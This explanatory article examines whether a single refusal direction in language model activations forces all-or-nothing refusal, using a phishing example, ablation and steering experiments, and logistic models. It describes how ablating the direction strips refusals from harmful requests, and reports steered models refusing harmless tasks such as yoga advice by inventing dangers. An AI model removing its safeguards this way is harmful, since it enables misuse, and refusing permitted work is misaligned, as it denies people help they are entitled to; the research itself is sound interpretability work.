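# Does a single refusal direction force a language model to refuse all or nothing?

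## What a refusal direction is and what partial refusal would mean

A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations that controls whether the model refuses. Moving the activations further along it makes the model decline requests, and removing it makes the model stop declining them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported one such direction in each of 13 open chat models, meaning models with public weights whose developers trained them to follow instructions and to turn down harmful ones. When a user makes a harmless and a harmful request together, a chat model may refuse both. A single refusal direction could explain this, depending on what a direction can represent and what a partial refusal would look like.

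### How a request becomes a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, several dozen in most chat models. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It usually holds a few thousand numbers, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, called activation space.

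A layer does not overwrite the activation that it receives. It computes something and adds the result. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, and the layer does this:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Attn is attention, which brings in information from the tokens up to and including position $i$. MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. This process has no separate step for deciding whether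 to refuse.

Chat models wrap the conversation in a chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens. The user's turn consists of an opening marker, the request and a closing marker, and another marker then opens the assistant's turn. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an activation in the middle of the request cannot reflect later words. The template tokens after the request are the first positions that can draw on all of it, and the model computes the first token of its reply from the last of them. These closing tokens are the decision position, where researchers usually read the refusal signal. If the request has two parts, every activation there can contain information from both.

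### Concepts as directions

A direction is a fixed vector in activation space. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three claims it covers: a linear classifier can detect a concept from the activations, moving the activations along the concept's direction changes what the model writes, and an activation is a sum of such directions. The first claim might hold for a concept even if the second does not, so experiments on refusal test both.

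The number that says how far an activation extends along a direction is the projection. Write $x$ for the activation and $\hat{r}$ for the direction, scaled to length 1. Then

$$s = \hat{r} \cdot x$$

where the dot means: multiply the matching entries and add up the products. In two dimensions, take $\hat{r} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $x = (2,\ 1)$. The projection is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$. The activation $(-2,\ 4)$ lies somewhere else entirely and also has a projection of 2.0, so the projection keeps one fact about an activation and drops the rest. In a real model the vectors have thousands of entries, but $s$ is still a single number for each token at each layer. One direction therefore gives many projections over the course of a request and its reply.

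Researchers disagree about how literally to take the hypothesis that features are directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all features are, with different features at right angles so that changing one doesn't affect the others. A refusal direction requires only the weak version. The strong version is hard to reconcile with superposition, in which models store many features in overlapping regions of activation space. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that, because of this overlap, a direction recovered from a limited set of examples may also capture other differences between those examples. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that linearity can be approximate or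 local and still provide a useful way to influence behaviour.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is more sceptical. It proposes that a direction reflects statistics of the answers the model might give, and that it matches a human concept only to the extent that the researchers' labels line up with how those answers group together. Arditi and colleagues are also cautious. They use "refusal direction" to describe what happens when someone changes the projection onto the vector, and they allow that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no plain meaning at all. Later work finds signals for harmfulness that are separate from refusal.

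### Steering and ablation

The projection on some direction may be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. This correlation doesn't show that the direction helps produce the refusal, because harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in topic, vocabulary and tone, and the direction could track any of these instead. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) supports this concern, reporting that the vector that detects a concept can be very different from the one that steers it, even when both work by linear operations.

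To test whether the direction causes refusal, researchers use steering and ablation. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Ablation removes only the part of each activation that lies along the direction, so the projection becomes zero. In the two-dimensional example, steering by three units raises the projection from 2.0 to 5.0, and ablation reduces it to 0. The user's words stay the same, so any change in the reply must come from the change in the activations. Arditi and colleagues call their direction necessary for refusal because ablating it makes a model answer requests it would have refused, and sufficient because adding it makes a model refuse requests it would have answered.

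*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a two-part definition. First, steering with a larger multiple of the direction should only raise the probability of refusal. Second, ablating the direction should make the model answer harmful requests it previously refused, while leaving its normal behaviour on harmless requests intact. The condition about harmless requests matters because ablation could also stop refusals by badly damaging the model.

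Steering can push activations to values that no ordinary request would produce, and Wollschläger and colleagues note that the model's output degenerates if too large a multiple of the direction is added. A successful intervention on one direction also doesn't rule out other directions with the same effect.

### A request with two parts

A mixed request has at least one harmless part and at least one part that the model should decline. An example is "explain how to recognise phishing emails, and write one that impersonates my bank". Phishing emails pose as messages from a trusted sender to get passwords or money from the recipient. The explanation helps people protect themselves, but the model should decline to write the email because someone could send it as is.

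Context could change the verdict on the email. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first draft of the company's document on how its models should behave, mentions a security firm that wants phishing emails to train its filters, and observes that the same ability is harmful in the hands of scammers. The example here comes with no such context, and the assumption throughout is that the model should decline to write the email. Four replies are then worth telling apart:

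| Reply | On recognising phishing | On the bank email |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | Declines | Declines |
| Full compliance | Explains in detail | Writes it |
| General answer to both parts | Makes broad remarks about odd senders and urgent demands | Makes broad remarks about how such emails imitate banks, with no text to send |
| Help with recognition only | Explains in detail | Declines |

Helping only with recognition is a component-level refusal, because the reply declines the harmful part of the request and answers the rest. OpenAI's stated policy favours such replies. The October version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes a user who wants to propose a business partnership to employees of a company called Acme and asks for their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. The approved reply declines to share the private data and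 helps with the partnership. Replying only "Sorry, I can't help with that" violates the policy, as does starting to collect the data.

The same document distinguishes between requests on a single subject, much as in the phishing example. It says a model should give a shopkeeper a list of common shoplifting methods to look out for, but refuse someone who wants to get away with shoplifting. These are targets, and how often models meet them is an empirical question.

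### Three meanings of graded refusal

Someone who denies that refusal is all or nothing might mean that a model can refuse in some samples and not in others, that it can answer in less detail, or that it can decline one part of a request. Papers do not distinguish these meanings very well, and the word "partial" means different things in different papers.

A model can refuse a request in one sample and answer it in the next because the software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one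 label.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 5.1% at temperature zero, where sampling is not random, and 23.6% at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to noise in the labelling. A shift from "refusal" to "partial", which means limited information with caveats, counts as a change of label, so the headline figure already includes some replies that vary in detail.

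A model can partially refuse within a single reply by giving less detail. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, use "partial compliance" for an answer that gives general information the user couldn't act on, without saying that it has refused. The 480 participants in their study reacted more mildly to this than to any other way of refusing, but the nine models they tested used it less often than the other ways. According to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI's earlier safety training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. The approach that replaced it in GPT-5 also allows high-level guidance without the operational detail.

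*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) treats this as a calibration problem, in which the task stays fixed while the kind and amount of help should change with the apparent intent. That framing suits a single question, such as one about virology. But the phishing request contains two tasks, and giving less detail on both produces the general answer in the table, which offers the user too little help with recognizing phishing.

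*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models partially comply with harmful requests, meaning that they deliver a recognisable part of what the user asked for. Across 200 prompts and 16 models, 17% of replies complied fully, 4% complied partially and 77% did not comply, with provider-side filters blocking most of the remainder. The prompts had no harmless part that a good reply should have answered, so the 4% does not estimate how often models refuse only the harmful part of a mixed request (component-level refusal).

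In the same data, 39% of refusals offered a safe alternative to the task. A response would fall into that group if the user asked only for the bank email and the model gave advice on spotting phishing instead. The same text would be a component-level refusal if it answered the mixed request, because there the user had also asked for the advice.

Each of these meanings needs its own evidence. A model might refuse the whole phishing request in six runs out of ten and comply with all of it in the other four. Its refusal rate would be an intermediate 60%, but none of its replies would refuse one part and answer the other. A second model might explain how to recognize phishing but decline to write the email in all ten runs, which is component-level refusal with no variation across samples. A third might give the same vague remarks on both parts every time, which shows only reduced detail.

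Wollschläger and colleagues' definition of a refusal direction requires that stronger steering make refusal more likely. An experiment that finds this effect shows that the share of sampled replies that refuse can change by degrees. It doesn't show whether a single reply can decline to write a fake bank email and still explain how to spot one.

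## The 2024 experiments that found one refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues first looked for the circuit behind refusal, meaning the particular neurons and attention heads that produce it. They describe this attempt in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview they posted in April 2024. They found a rough outline of the circuit but learned little from it. They then tried the simpler hypothesis that harmful requests of many kinds activate one shared feature in the residual stream, which triggers the refusal. If that is right, erasing the feature should stop refusals and injecting it should cause them. In the full paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, they tested both predictions on the 13 chat models, which have 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

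### The difference between two averages

To get a candidate for this feature, the researchers used a method called difference-in-means. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations within each group at the same layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Averaging mostly cancels differences within each group, such as whether a harmful request concerns malware or harassment, and keeps the consistent differences between the groups. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the harmful average is $(5,\ 4)$ and the harmless average is $(2,\ 0)$. Their difference is $r = (3,\ 4)$, which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. The harmful and harmless averages have projections of 6.2 and 1.2 onto $\hat{r}$. Adding $r$ to an activation therefore raises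 its projection by 5, the average gap between harmful and harmless requests.

The subtraction gives a different vector at each layer and each closing template token, so every model has many candidates. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on further requests and kept the one that best switched refusal off and on without changing much else.

Subtracting one average from the other gives one vector per layer and position for any model, however many dimensions refusal occupies, so the result is not evidence that refusal depends on a single direction. That evidence has to come from the effects of removing or adding the vector.

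The preview also gives a geometric argument that refusal is one-dimensional. The researchers ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points spreads out most. The first component alone separated harmful from harmless activations, and after a certain layer it matched the difference in means. They call this strong evidence, but it seems weaker than that, because whenever points form two well-separated clumps, the direction of greatest spread tends to run from one clump to the other. Activations for questions about cooking and questions about tax law might separate in the same way. Researchers who later looked for more refusal directions found them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 11 in Gemma 2 9B.

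### Switching refusal off and on

Ablation and steering both worked as predicted. Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark whose ten categories include disinformation, malware and physical harm. They tested steering on 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

The paper presents the results for all 13 models as bar charts. It also reports that ablation reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 95% to 1%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) gives exact rates for both tests on two models outside the original 13.

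| Model | Experiment by | Refusal of harmful requests, before and after ablation | Refusal of harmless requests, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Arditi and colleagues | 95% → 1% | Chart only |
| Gemma 2 9B | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* | 98% → 0% | 2% → 75% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* | 85% → 4% | 3% → 68% |

Ablation nearly eliminates refusal in all three. Steering is less complete, since the two models still answered a quarter to a third of the harmless requests. The direction is therefore "sufficient for refusal" on most requests, but not all.

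The ablation result was the more novel of the two. The preview calls the steering result unsurprising, noting that Zou and colleagues had already added a harmfulness direction to the model Vicuna 13B in 2023, which raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points.

The steered models gave odd replies to harmless requests. In the example that Arditi and colleagues print, the model declined to list the benefits of yoga for physical health. The preview has two similar replies from Gemma 7B. When asked for five books on machine learning, the model answered that providing them would be "unethical and potentially harmful". When asked why gamification matters in education, it warned that gamification can be addictive. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), a steered Gemma 2 9B refused to explain how to learn Spanish and described language learning as potentially dangerous.

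In the last three of these examples, the model also makes up a danger to justify the refusal. This fits better with the vector representing something like "harm", which then leads the model to refuse, than with it carrying only an instruction to decline. Arditi and colleagues leave the "harm" reading open, and the refusal rates are compatible with both.

### What the prompts and scores left out

In the main experiments, each request was either entirely harmful or entirely harmless. Before computing the averages, the researchers dropped harmful requests that the model would probably answer and harmless ones that it would probably refuse. To decide which to drop, they estimated how likely a reply was to open like a refusal from the model's probabilities for the first token.

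The filter makes the contrast cleaner, but it leaves only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The resulting vector could therefore track the model's judgement that a request is harmful, its decision to refuse, or a mix of both, and averaging over these requests can't show which. The filter also excludes over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that one vector captures the refusal of harmful requests across tasks, while over-refusal involves directions that vary from task to task.

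Neither average includes mixed requests such as the one about phishing. In the two-dimensional example, the phishing request's activation at the decision position might have a projection of 3.7, halfway between the groups, or 6.2, like the wholly harmful requests. The 2024 results are compatible with both.

Even if the researchers had used mixed requests, their scores would have hidden a component-level refusal. The refusal score was 1 if the reply contained at least one phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant", and 0 otherwise. The phrase could stand anywhere in the reply. A second score, for the ablation test, was 1 if Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, judged the reply safe. Applied to the four possible replies to the phishing request, the scores would probably come out like this:

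| Reply | Refusal score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Full compliance | 0 | 0 |
| General answer to both parts | 0 | 1 |
| Help with recognition only | 1 | 1 |

A model that explains phishing well and then writes "I'm sorry, but I can't write the email" gets the same two scores as a model that refuses everything. In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues discuss replies that mix refusal and compliance, but the headline rates don't count these replies separately.

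This way of scoring is common. *WildGuard* (2024) presents a tool for moderating conversations with language models. Its labelling guide uses the term "selective refusal" for replies that, like the fourth in the table, help with some parts of a request and decline others. The guide counts these replies as refusals, so the final labels don't show that the model helped with part of the request.

The choice of vector adds to the problem. Arditi and colleagues picked the candidate that was best at turning refusal on and off, judged by how likely the reply was to open like a refusal. A direction that made a model help with half a request and decline the rest would have scored badly, because such replies often open with the help. The procedure therefore favoured directions that turn refusal entirely on or off.

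The final tests used different requests from those used to select the vector, so the result is not circular. Moreover, in the preview, the researchers chose the vector only for how well removing it stopped refusals, yet adding it still caused them.

The main steering test also used only one strength. The researchers added the whole of $r$, which moves a harmless request from a projection of 2.0 to one of 7.0, well inside the harmful range. An appendix reports the reverse test, which subtracts the whole vector. These tests compare a low projection with a high one, so finding out what a model does in between requires experiments that vary the strength.

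Both interventions also applied to every token, raising or erasing the signal across the whole request and reply. This is a good way to test whether the direction matters, but it can't show where the model normally uses it, or whether the projection could be low in one part of a reply and high in another.

All the prompts are wholly harmful or wholly harmless, except for one in the appendices. It lists five requests, and the model sorts them into those to accept and those to reject. This is some evidence that a model can judge requests differently when they appear in the same prompt. But it is only one example, and the model labels the requests without carrying them out. Labelling "recognise phishing" and "write the email" correctly is also easier than writing a reply that does the first but not the second.

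The authors say in the preview that they are not certain the finding will hold for future models. Many models now write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they reply. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that their chain of thought partly resists steering unless the model generates it again with the steering in place. It concluded that refusal depends on the written reasoning as well as the residual stream.

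### From one direction to whole refusals

The 2024 result suggests that a model might refuse the whole phishing request because it has one signal for refusal and that signal is on. A full argument for this explanation needs four premises.

1. One number allows only two outcomes, refusing and complying.
2. Apart from the projection onto the refusal direction, the model holds no information about harm that it could use in writing its reply.
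3. The model reads the projection once, at the decision position, for the request as a whole.
4. The geometry comes before the behaviour and causes it. The model refuses whole requests because it has a single refusal direction.

Under these premises, the model must refuse both parts of the phishing request or answer both. The request produces a single number, which determines whether the model refuses or complies. The model has no other information that would mark the question about recognising phishing as harmless and the bank email as harmful, and it can't decide again when it reaches the email.

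If the first premise fails, an intermediate projection might produce an intermediate reply, such as a vague answer to both questions, but that still wouldn't be a refusal of only the email. If the second fails, the refusal direction might indicate that something in the request calls for a refusal while a separate signal identifies the email. If the third fails, one direction could be enough to refuse only the email, because its projection could stay low during the explanation and rise when the model turns to the email. The fourth premise matters because training a model mostly on examples in which the whole reply is a refusal could produce both a single direction and whole refusals. In that case, the direction would not explain why the model refuses whole requests.

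The 2024 experiments don't test the first of these premises, since they used only two settings and two labels. They partly support the second, because the ablation result shows that the model's other knowledge about harm rarely makes it refuse once the direction is gone. That knowledge might still help determine which requests an intact model refuses. According to the preview, the harmfulness directions that Zou and colleagues found in Vicuna 13B still classified requests accurately when changes to the wording made the model refuse less often. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports a task in which steering along a harmfulness direction has the opposite effect to steering along a refusal direction.

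Interventions that treat every token alike do not support the third premise. The researchers chose to measure the signal at the decision position, but a model may use the same direction again at later positions.

Arditi and colleagues report in an appendix that the direction is already present in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. This suggests that some of the geometry exists before chat training. But in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, a direction computed from the base model itself had little effect on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Adding it raised refusal of harmless requests from 2% to only 9%, compared with 75% for the chat model's own direction. Ablating it left refusal of harmful requests at 87%.

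In Qwen 1.5 0.5B the base direction did better, at 27% when added and 13% when ablated, though this result is also classed as a failure in the paper. Training seems to change at least some of what matters for refusal. Even if a direction existed from the start, it could have acquired its all-or-nothing role later.

Arditi and colleagues do not conclude that refusal must be all or nothing. They come closest in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, where they suggest that once the feature is present, the model writes in "a sort of 'should refuse' mode". A footnote compares it to what researchers at Anthropic have called high-level action features, which trigger a behaviour that lasts for many tokens. A mode that lasts for the whole reply would be close to the third premise. But they are discussing harmful instructions in general and do not consider requests with a harmless part.

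*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* comes close to the first premise. It identifies several distinct refusal directions but describes steering along them as working like a single control knob. This description does not imply that there are only two outcomes, since a knob can have settings between off and full.

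## How a single direction can carry degrees of refusal

A projection is a continuous number, which contradicts the first premise in the argument for whole refusals, that one number allows only two outcomes. The projection can be 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and a model could respond differently to each. Whether it does depends on how the later layers turn the projection into probabilities for the next token, and on how the software picks a token from them.

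### From a projection to a chance of refusing

Suppose that the probability of a refusal depends only on the projection $s$ and follows a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(s-\theta)}}$$

The threshold $\theta$ is the projection at which refusing and complying are equally likely, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. This example uses made-up values, $k = 4$ and $\theta = 1$. At $s = 0.5$, the exponential is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, so the probability of refusal is $1/8.4$, or about 0.12. The probability is 0.5 at $s = 1$ and about 0.88 at $s = 1.5$.

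A larger $k$ squeezes the same rise into a narrower range:

| Projection | Chance of refusal, $k = 4$ | Chance of refusal, $k = 20$ | If the software always takes the likelier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.005% | Complies |
| 0.9 | 40% | 12% | Complies |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| 1.1 | 60% | 88% | Refuses |
| 1.5 | 88% | 99.995% | Refuses |

With $k = 20$, the chance of refusal rises from 12% to 88% between projections of 0.9 and 1.1. If few requests have projections in that range, the model's refusals will look all-or-nothing.

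The last column has a step at the threshold even if the underlying curve is gentle. In this two-option model, sampling at temperature $T$ is equivalent to replacing $k$ with $k/T$, so halving the temperature doubles the steepness. At temperature zero, the software always picks the likelier option. This fits Larsen's finding that Llama 3.1 8B's verdict changed on far fewer harmful prompts at temperature zero than at temperature 1.

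A model could therefore refuse in an all-or-nothing way because its curve is steep or because of how the software samples, and neither depends much on the number of refusal directions. A model with ten refusal directions could still refuse this way if it added up the projections and passed the total through a steep curve.

The slope in the $k = 4$ column is a change in how often the model refuses, not in how much it helps within each reply. At a 12% chance of refusing, the model refuses the whole phishing request in about 12 replies out of 100 and does both tasks in the other 88. This mix of full refusals and full answers might be more likely because each token builds on the ones before it, so a reply that happens to open with "I can't" will tend to continue as a refusal.

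Researchers can measure the slope more finely than by counting refusals. Rearranging the logistic function gives the log-odds of refusal:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = k(s-\theta)$$

In the $k = 4$ example, projections of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have log-odds of −2, 0 and 2. Projections of 3 and 4 have log-odds of 8 and 12, although the model would refuse almost every time at both. A log-odds score therefore still shows a difference when the refusal rates are all close to 100%.

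Such a score could take its probability from the model's first token, as Arditi and colleagues did when they chose their vector. Like their method, it would then be unreliable for replies that help first and decline later.

### Refusal rates at different steering strengths

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports how refusal changes as steering gets stronger. The researchers steered Gemma 2 9B along each of their 11 refusal directions, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The WildGuard classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or not. Each direction has length 1, so the steering strength is the amount steering adds to the projection. The table gives three of the directions, each with the refusal rate on harmful prompts, then the over-refusal rate on harmless prompts.

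| Prompts used to compute the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests of many kinds | 95%, 25% | 97%, 59% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| Requests for professional advice | 94%, 29% | 98%, 82% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 94%, 20% | 92%, 38% | 94%, 47% | 98%, 88% |

Over-refusal can be partial. For incomplete requests, it rises from 20% to 88% over the tested range of strengths, and for the general harmful direction it passes through 59%. Refusal of harmful prompts is already near its maximum at strength 10, so it can't increase much further.

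For the general harmful direction, the gap between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts narrows from 70 percentage points at strength 10 to 1 point at strength 60, because the model refuses nearly everything at high strengths. The logistic model predicts this pattern if steering adds the same amount to every prompt's projection and the harmful prompts start closer to the threshold or beyond it.

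The start of the curves is less clear. The researchers built the test set so that the unsteered model had refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, and the appendix describes both rates as starting at 50% and rising. But over-refusal at strength 10 is only 20% to 29%, depending on the direction, so it would have to fall by about half before it rose.

One possible reason is that rerunning the model did not reproduce the replies that the researchers used to sort the prompts. The results for Llama 3 8B suggest this, since the table gives 44% and 26% for the unsteered model. The increase from strength 10 to 100 is probably more reliable than any comparison with the 50% baseline.

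In Llama, increasing the steering strength along the general harmful direction from 0 to 1 raised refusal of harmful prompts from 44% to 58% and over-refusal from 26% to 31%. At 2.5, the strength used in the main results, the rates were 99% and 100%. The accuracies listed next to the low-strength rates are inconsistent with them, so these figures are best read as a trend. The units of strength also differ between models, and 2.5 in Llama has roughly the same effect as 100 in Gemma.

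Even a perfectly measured curve of this kind would not show whether any single prompt has an intermediate chance of refusal. Suppose a model's chance of refusing rises very steeply at the threshold, and ten harmless prompts have projections 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 below it. Steering by 0.55 pushes five of them over. The refusal rate is then 50%, although the model always refuses those five prompts and always answers the other five. To distinguish this from a gradual rise in each prompt's chance of refusal, researchers would need to sample many replies to the same prompt at the same steering strength.

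Different kinds of prompts seem to start at different distances from the threshold. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) studied politically sensitive questions, which Chinese open models often avoid. They steered Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, towards refusal and tested it on 100 general prompts and on questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing.

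The unsteered model refused 25% of the political questions. Steering raised this to nearly 50% with minimal effect on the general prompts, and to 72% with a modest increase in refusals of general prompts. When the researchers tried to reach 100%, the model also refused most of the general prompts. Steering with one direction thus produced several intermediate refusal rates but did not cleanly separate political questions from other prompts.

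*Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The researchers wanted these models to refuse questions outside a permitted set of subjects. Steering brought the refusal rate to 95% for forbidden questions, but also to 97% for permitted ones. The researchers then trained the steering component to leave the activations for permitted questions nearly unchanged. The refusal rate for permitted questions fell to 0.5%, while the rate for forbidden ones stayed at 95%.

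The amount of steering can therefore depend on the request. But the refusal vector alone doesn't provide a way to tell permitted questions from forbidden ones, so the component that sets the amount needs another way to do this.

### Setting the projection to a fixed value

Steering adds the same amount to every request's projection, so projections that start out different stay different. In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) asked whether a given setting could produce the same degree of refusal for every request. With such a method, which they call standardized, a setting of 1 should make the model refuse and a setting of 0 should make it comply, whatever the user asks.

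Their argument starts from the zero point of the scale. The projection $\hat{r} \cdot x$ is a linear function of the activation, so it has no constant term and is zero when the activation is zero. Typical activations lie far from this point, so it need not correspond to an absence of refusal. An affine function adds a constant, which lets researchers set the zero at a meaningful point, such as the average for harmless requests.

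In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmless average had a projection of 1.2 and the harmful average had one of 6.2. An affine refusal score for that example is

$$a = \frac{s - 1.2}{6.2 - 1.2}$$

This score is 0 at the harmless average, 1 at the harmful average and 0.5 at a projection of 3.7, halfway between them. Ablation sets the projection to zero, which in this example gives $a = -0.24$. That is lower than the score of a typical harmless request, so ablation would move the model past ordinary compliance. When Marshall and colleagues set the projection to zero in this way in a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network, the model produced nonsense.

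Their own method sets the projection of every activation at one layer to the value that corresponds to a chosen $a$. In the example, ordinary steering by adding 5 moves the harmless average to 6.2 and the harmful average to 11.2, whereas setting $a = 1$ moves both to 6.2. If refusal depended only on this projection, the model would then be equally likely to refuse harmful and harmless requests.

Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten open models and used Llama 3 70B to judge whether each reply was a refusal. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal curves for harmful and harmless requests came closer together than with ordinary steering but did not coincide. They nearly met at settings of about −0.5 and 1.5, both outside the range between the two averages.

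Between those settings, requests with the same projection at that layer could have different chances of refusal. This conflicts with the simplest version of the logistic model, in which the chance of refusal depends only on $s$. The threshold might differ from request to request, or later layers might use other information about harm. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their vector might be flawed or that removing the projection does not fully erase the information. In their preliminary tests, a more sophisticated way of erasing it did not make the method more standardized.

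The result supports a continuous scale with something close to a switch at each end, at least for one model. It also weakens the idea that this scale alone determines what the model does. Standardized steering is defined in terms of the degree of a behaviour, but the experiment measured how often the model refused, so it can't show whether a setting of 0.5 leads to half-helpful answers.

### A confidence score for refusal

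García-Ferrero and colleagues compared the projection with a graded score instead of a yes-or-no label. They generated five answers to each prompt and used a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, to label each answer +1 for a refusal or −1 for a non-refusal. The refusal confidence is a weighted average of the labels:

$$c = \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the label of answer $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and an answer gets more weight if the model gave its tokens a higher average log-probability. If all five answers are equally likely and three are refusals, the confidence is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. A confidence of 1 means every answer was a refusal, and −1 means none was.

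The researchers calculated the correlation between this score and the projection at each layer of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. It peaked at 0.835 in one of the deeper layers. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, so the projection predicts the score well, but this is weaker evidence for degrees of refusal than it looks.

Two well-separated groups can produce a correlation this high without any intermediate cases. If half of the prompts score exactly +1, half score exactly −1, and the two groups' average projections lie three within-group standard deviations apart, the correlation is 0.83. Many of the prompts in this study were chosen because they tend to elicit either refusal or compliance, so many scores probably lie near the two ends. Measuring the correlation only among prompts with intermediate scores would be a better test.

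It is also unclear what an intermediate score means here. According to the paper, the five answers came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so answers to the same prompt should be nearly identical and get the same label. But the judge sampled its verdicts at a temperature of 0.6, so some intermediate scores might come from inconsistent labels for a borderline answer. An answer that is hard to label may well be a partial one, but that isn't the same as a model that refuses some of the time.

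The refusal rates that the researchers report also don't show how high each score was. They count a prompt as refused if its confidence score is above zero, so a prompt at 0.2 counts the same as one at 1.

A vector with thousands of sizeable entries is still a single direction. The vector $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, for example, uses both of its entries, and projecting onto it gives one number. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that the ten largest entries of their vector make up only 1.9% of its total magnitude. They conclude that the refusal information is spread over many dimensions, which they think complicates the claim that refusal is one-dimensional. The spread means that no small set of entries carries the signal, but it doesn't determine how many directions the model uses.

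### Replies between refusal and compliance

An intermediate refusal rate could come from hedged or partial replies, or from a mix of full refusals and full answers. The strength curves don't show which, because each reply was labelled as either a refusal or a non-refusal. Whether a partial reply counts as a refusal depends on who or what labels it.

Lists of refusal phrases are especially unreliable for this purpose. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) checked a phrase-based scorer like the one Arditi and colleagues used. They steered models with individual features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a small set of active features, many of them interpretable. They then compared the scorer's labels with an independent judge's on 160 of the replies, spread evenly over eight steering strengths from 0 to 20.

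When the scorer labelled a reply as a refusal, the judge agreed 97.9% of the time. But the scorer found only 46 of the 80 refusals, or 57.5%. It missed soft refusals, which decline without a standard phrase, for example by objecting that a request "perpetuates a harmful stereotype". If such replies are common at intermediate strengths, a phrase-based scorer will count them as compliance, and the model will seem to start refusing at a higher strength than it does.

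At high strengths the scorer failed for a different reason. Its agreement with the judge fell to 60% at strength 10 and 50% at strength 20. Half of the sampled replies at each strength were refusals, so labelling every reply as compliance would also have given 50% agreement. Khan and colleagues explain that the steered text collapsed into repetition, which contains no refusal phrases. A drop in measured refusal at the highest strengths could therefore mean that the model has become incoherent rather than more compliant.

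Classifiers do better than phrase matching, but they still have to label each partial reply as either a refusal or not. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared WildGuard with three human annotators on replies to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar. Where the annotators agreed, WildGuard matched them on 96.3% of replies, and phrase matching did so on 90.0%.

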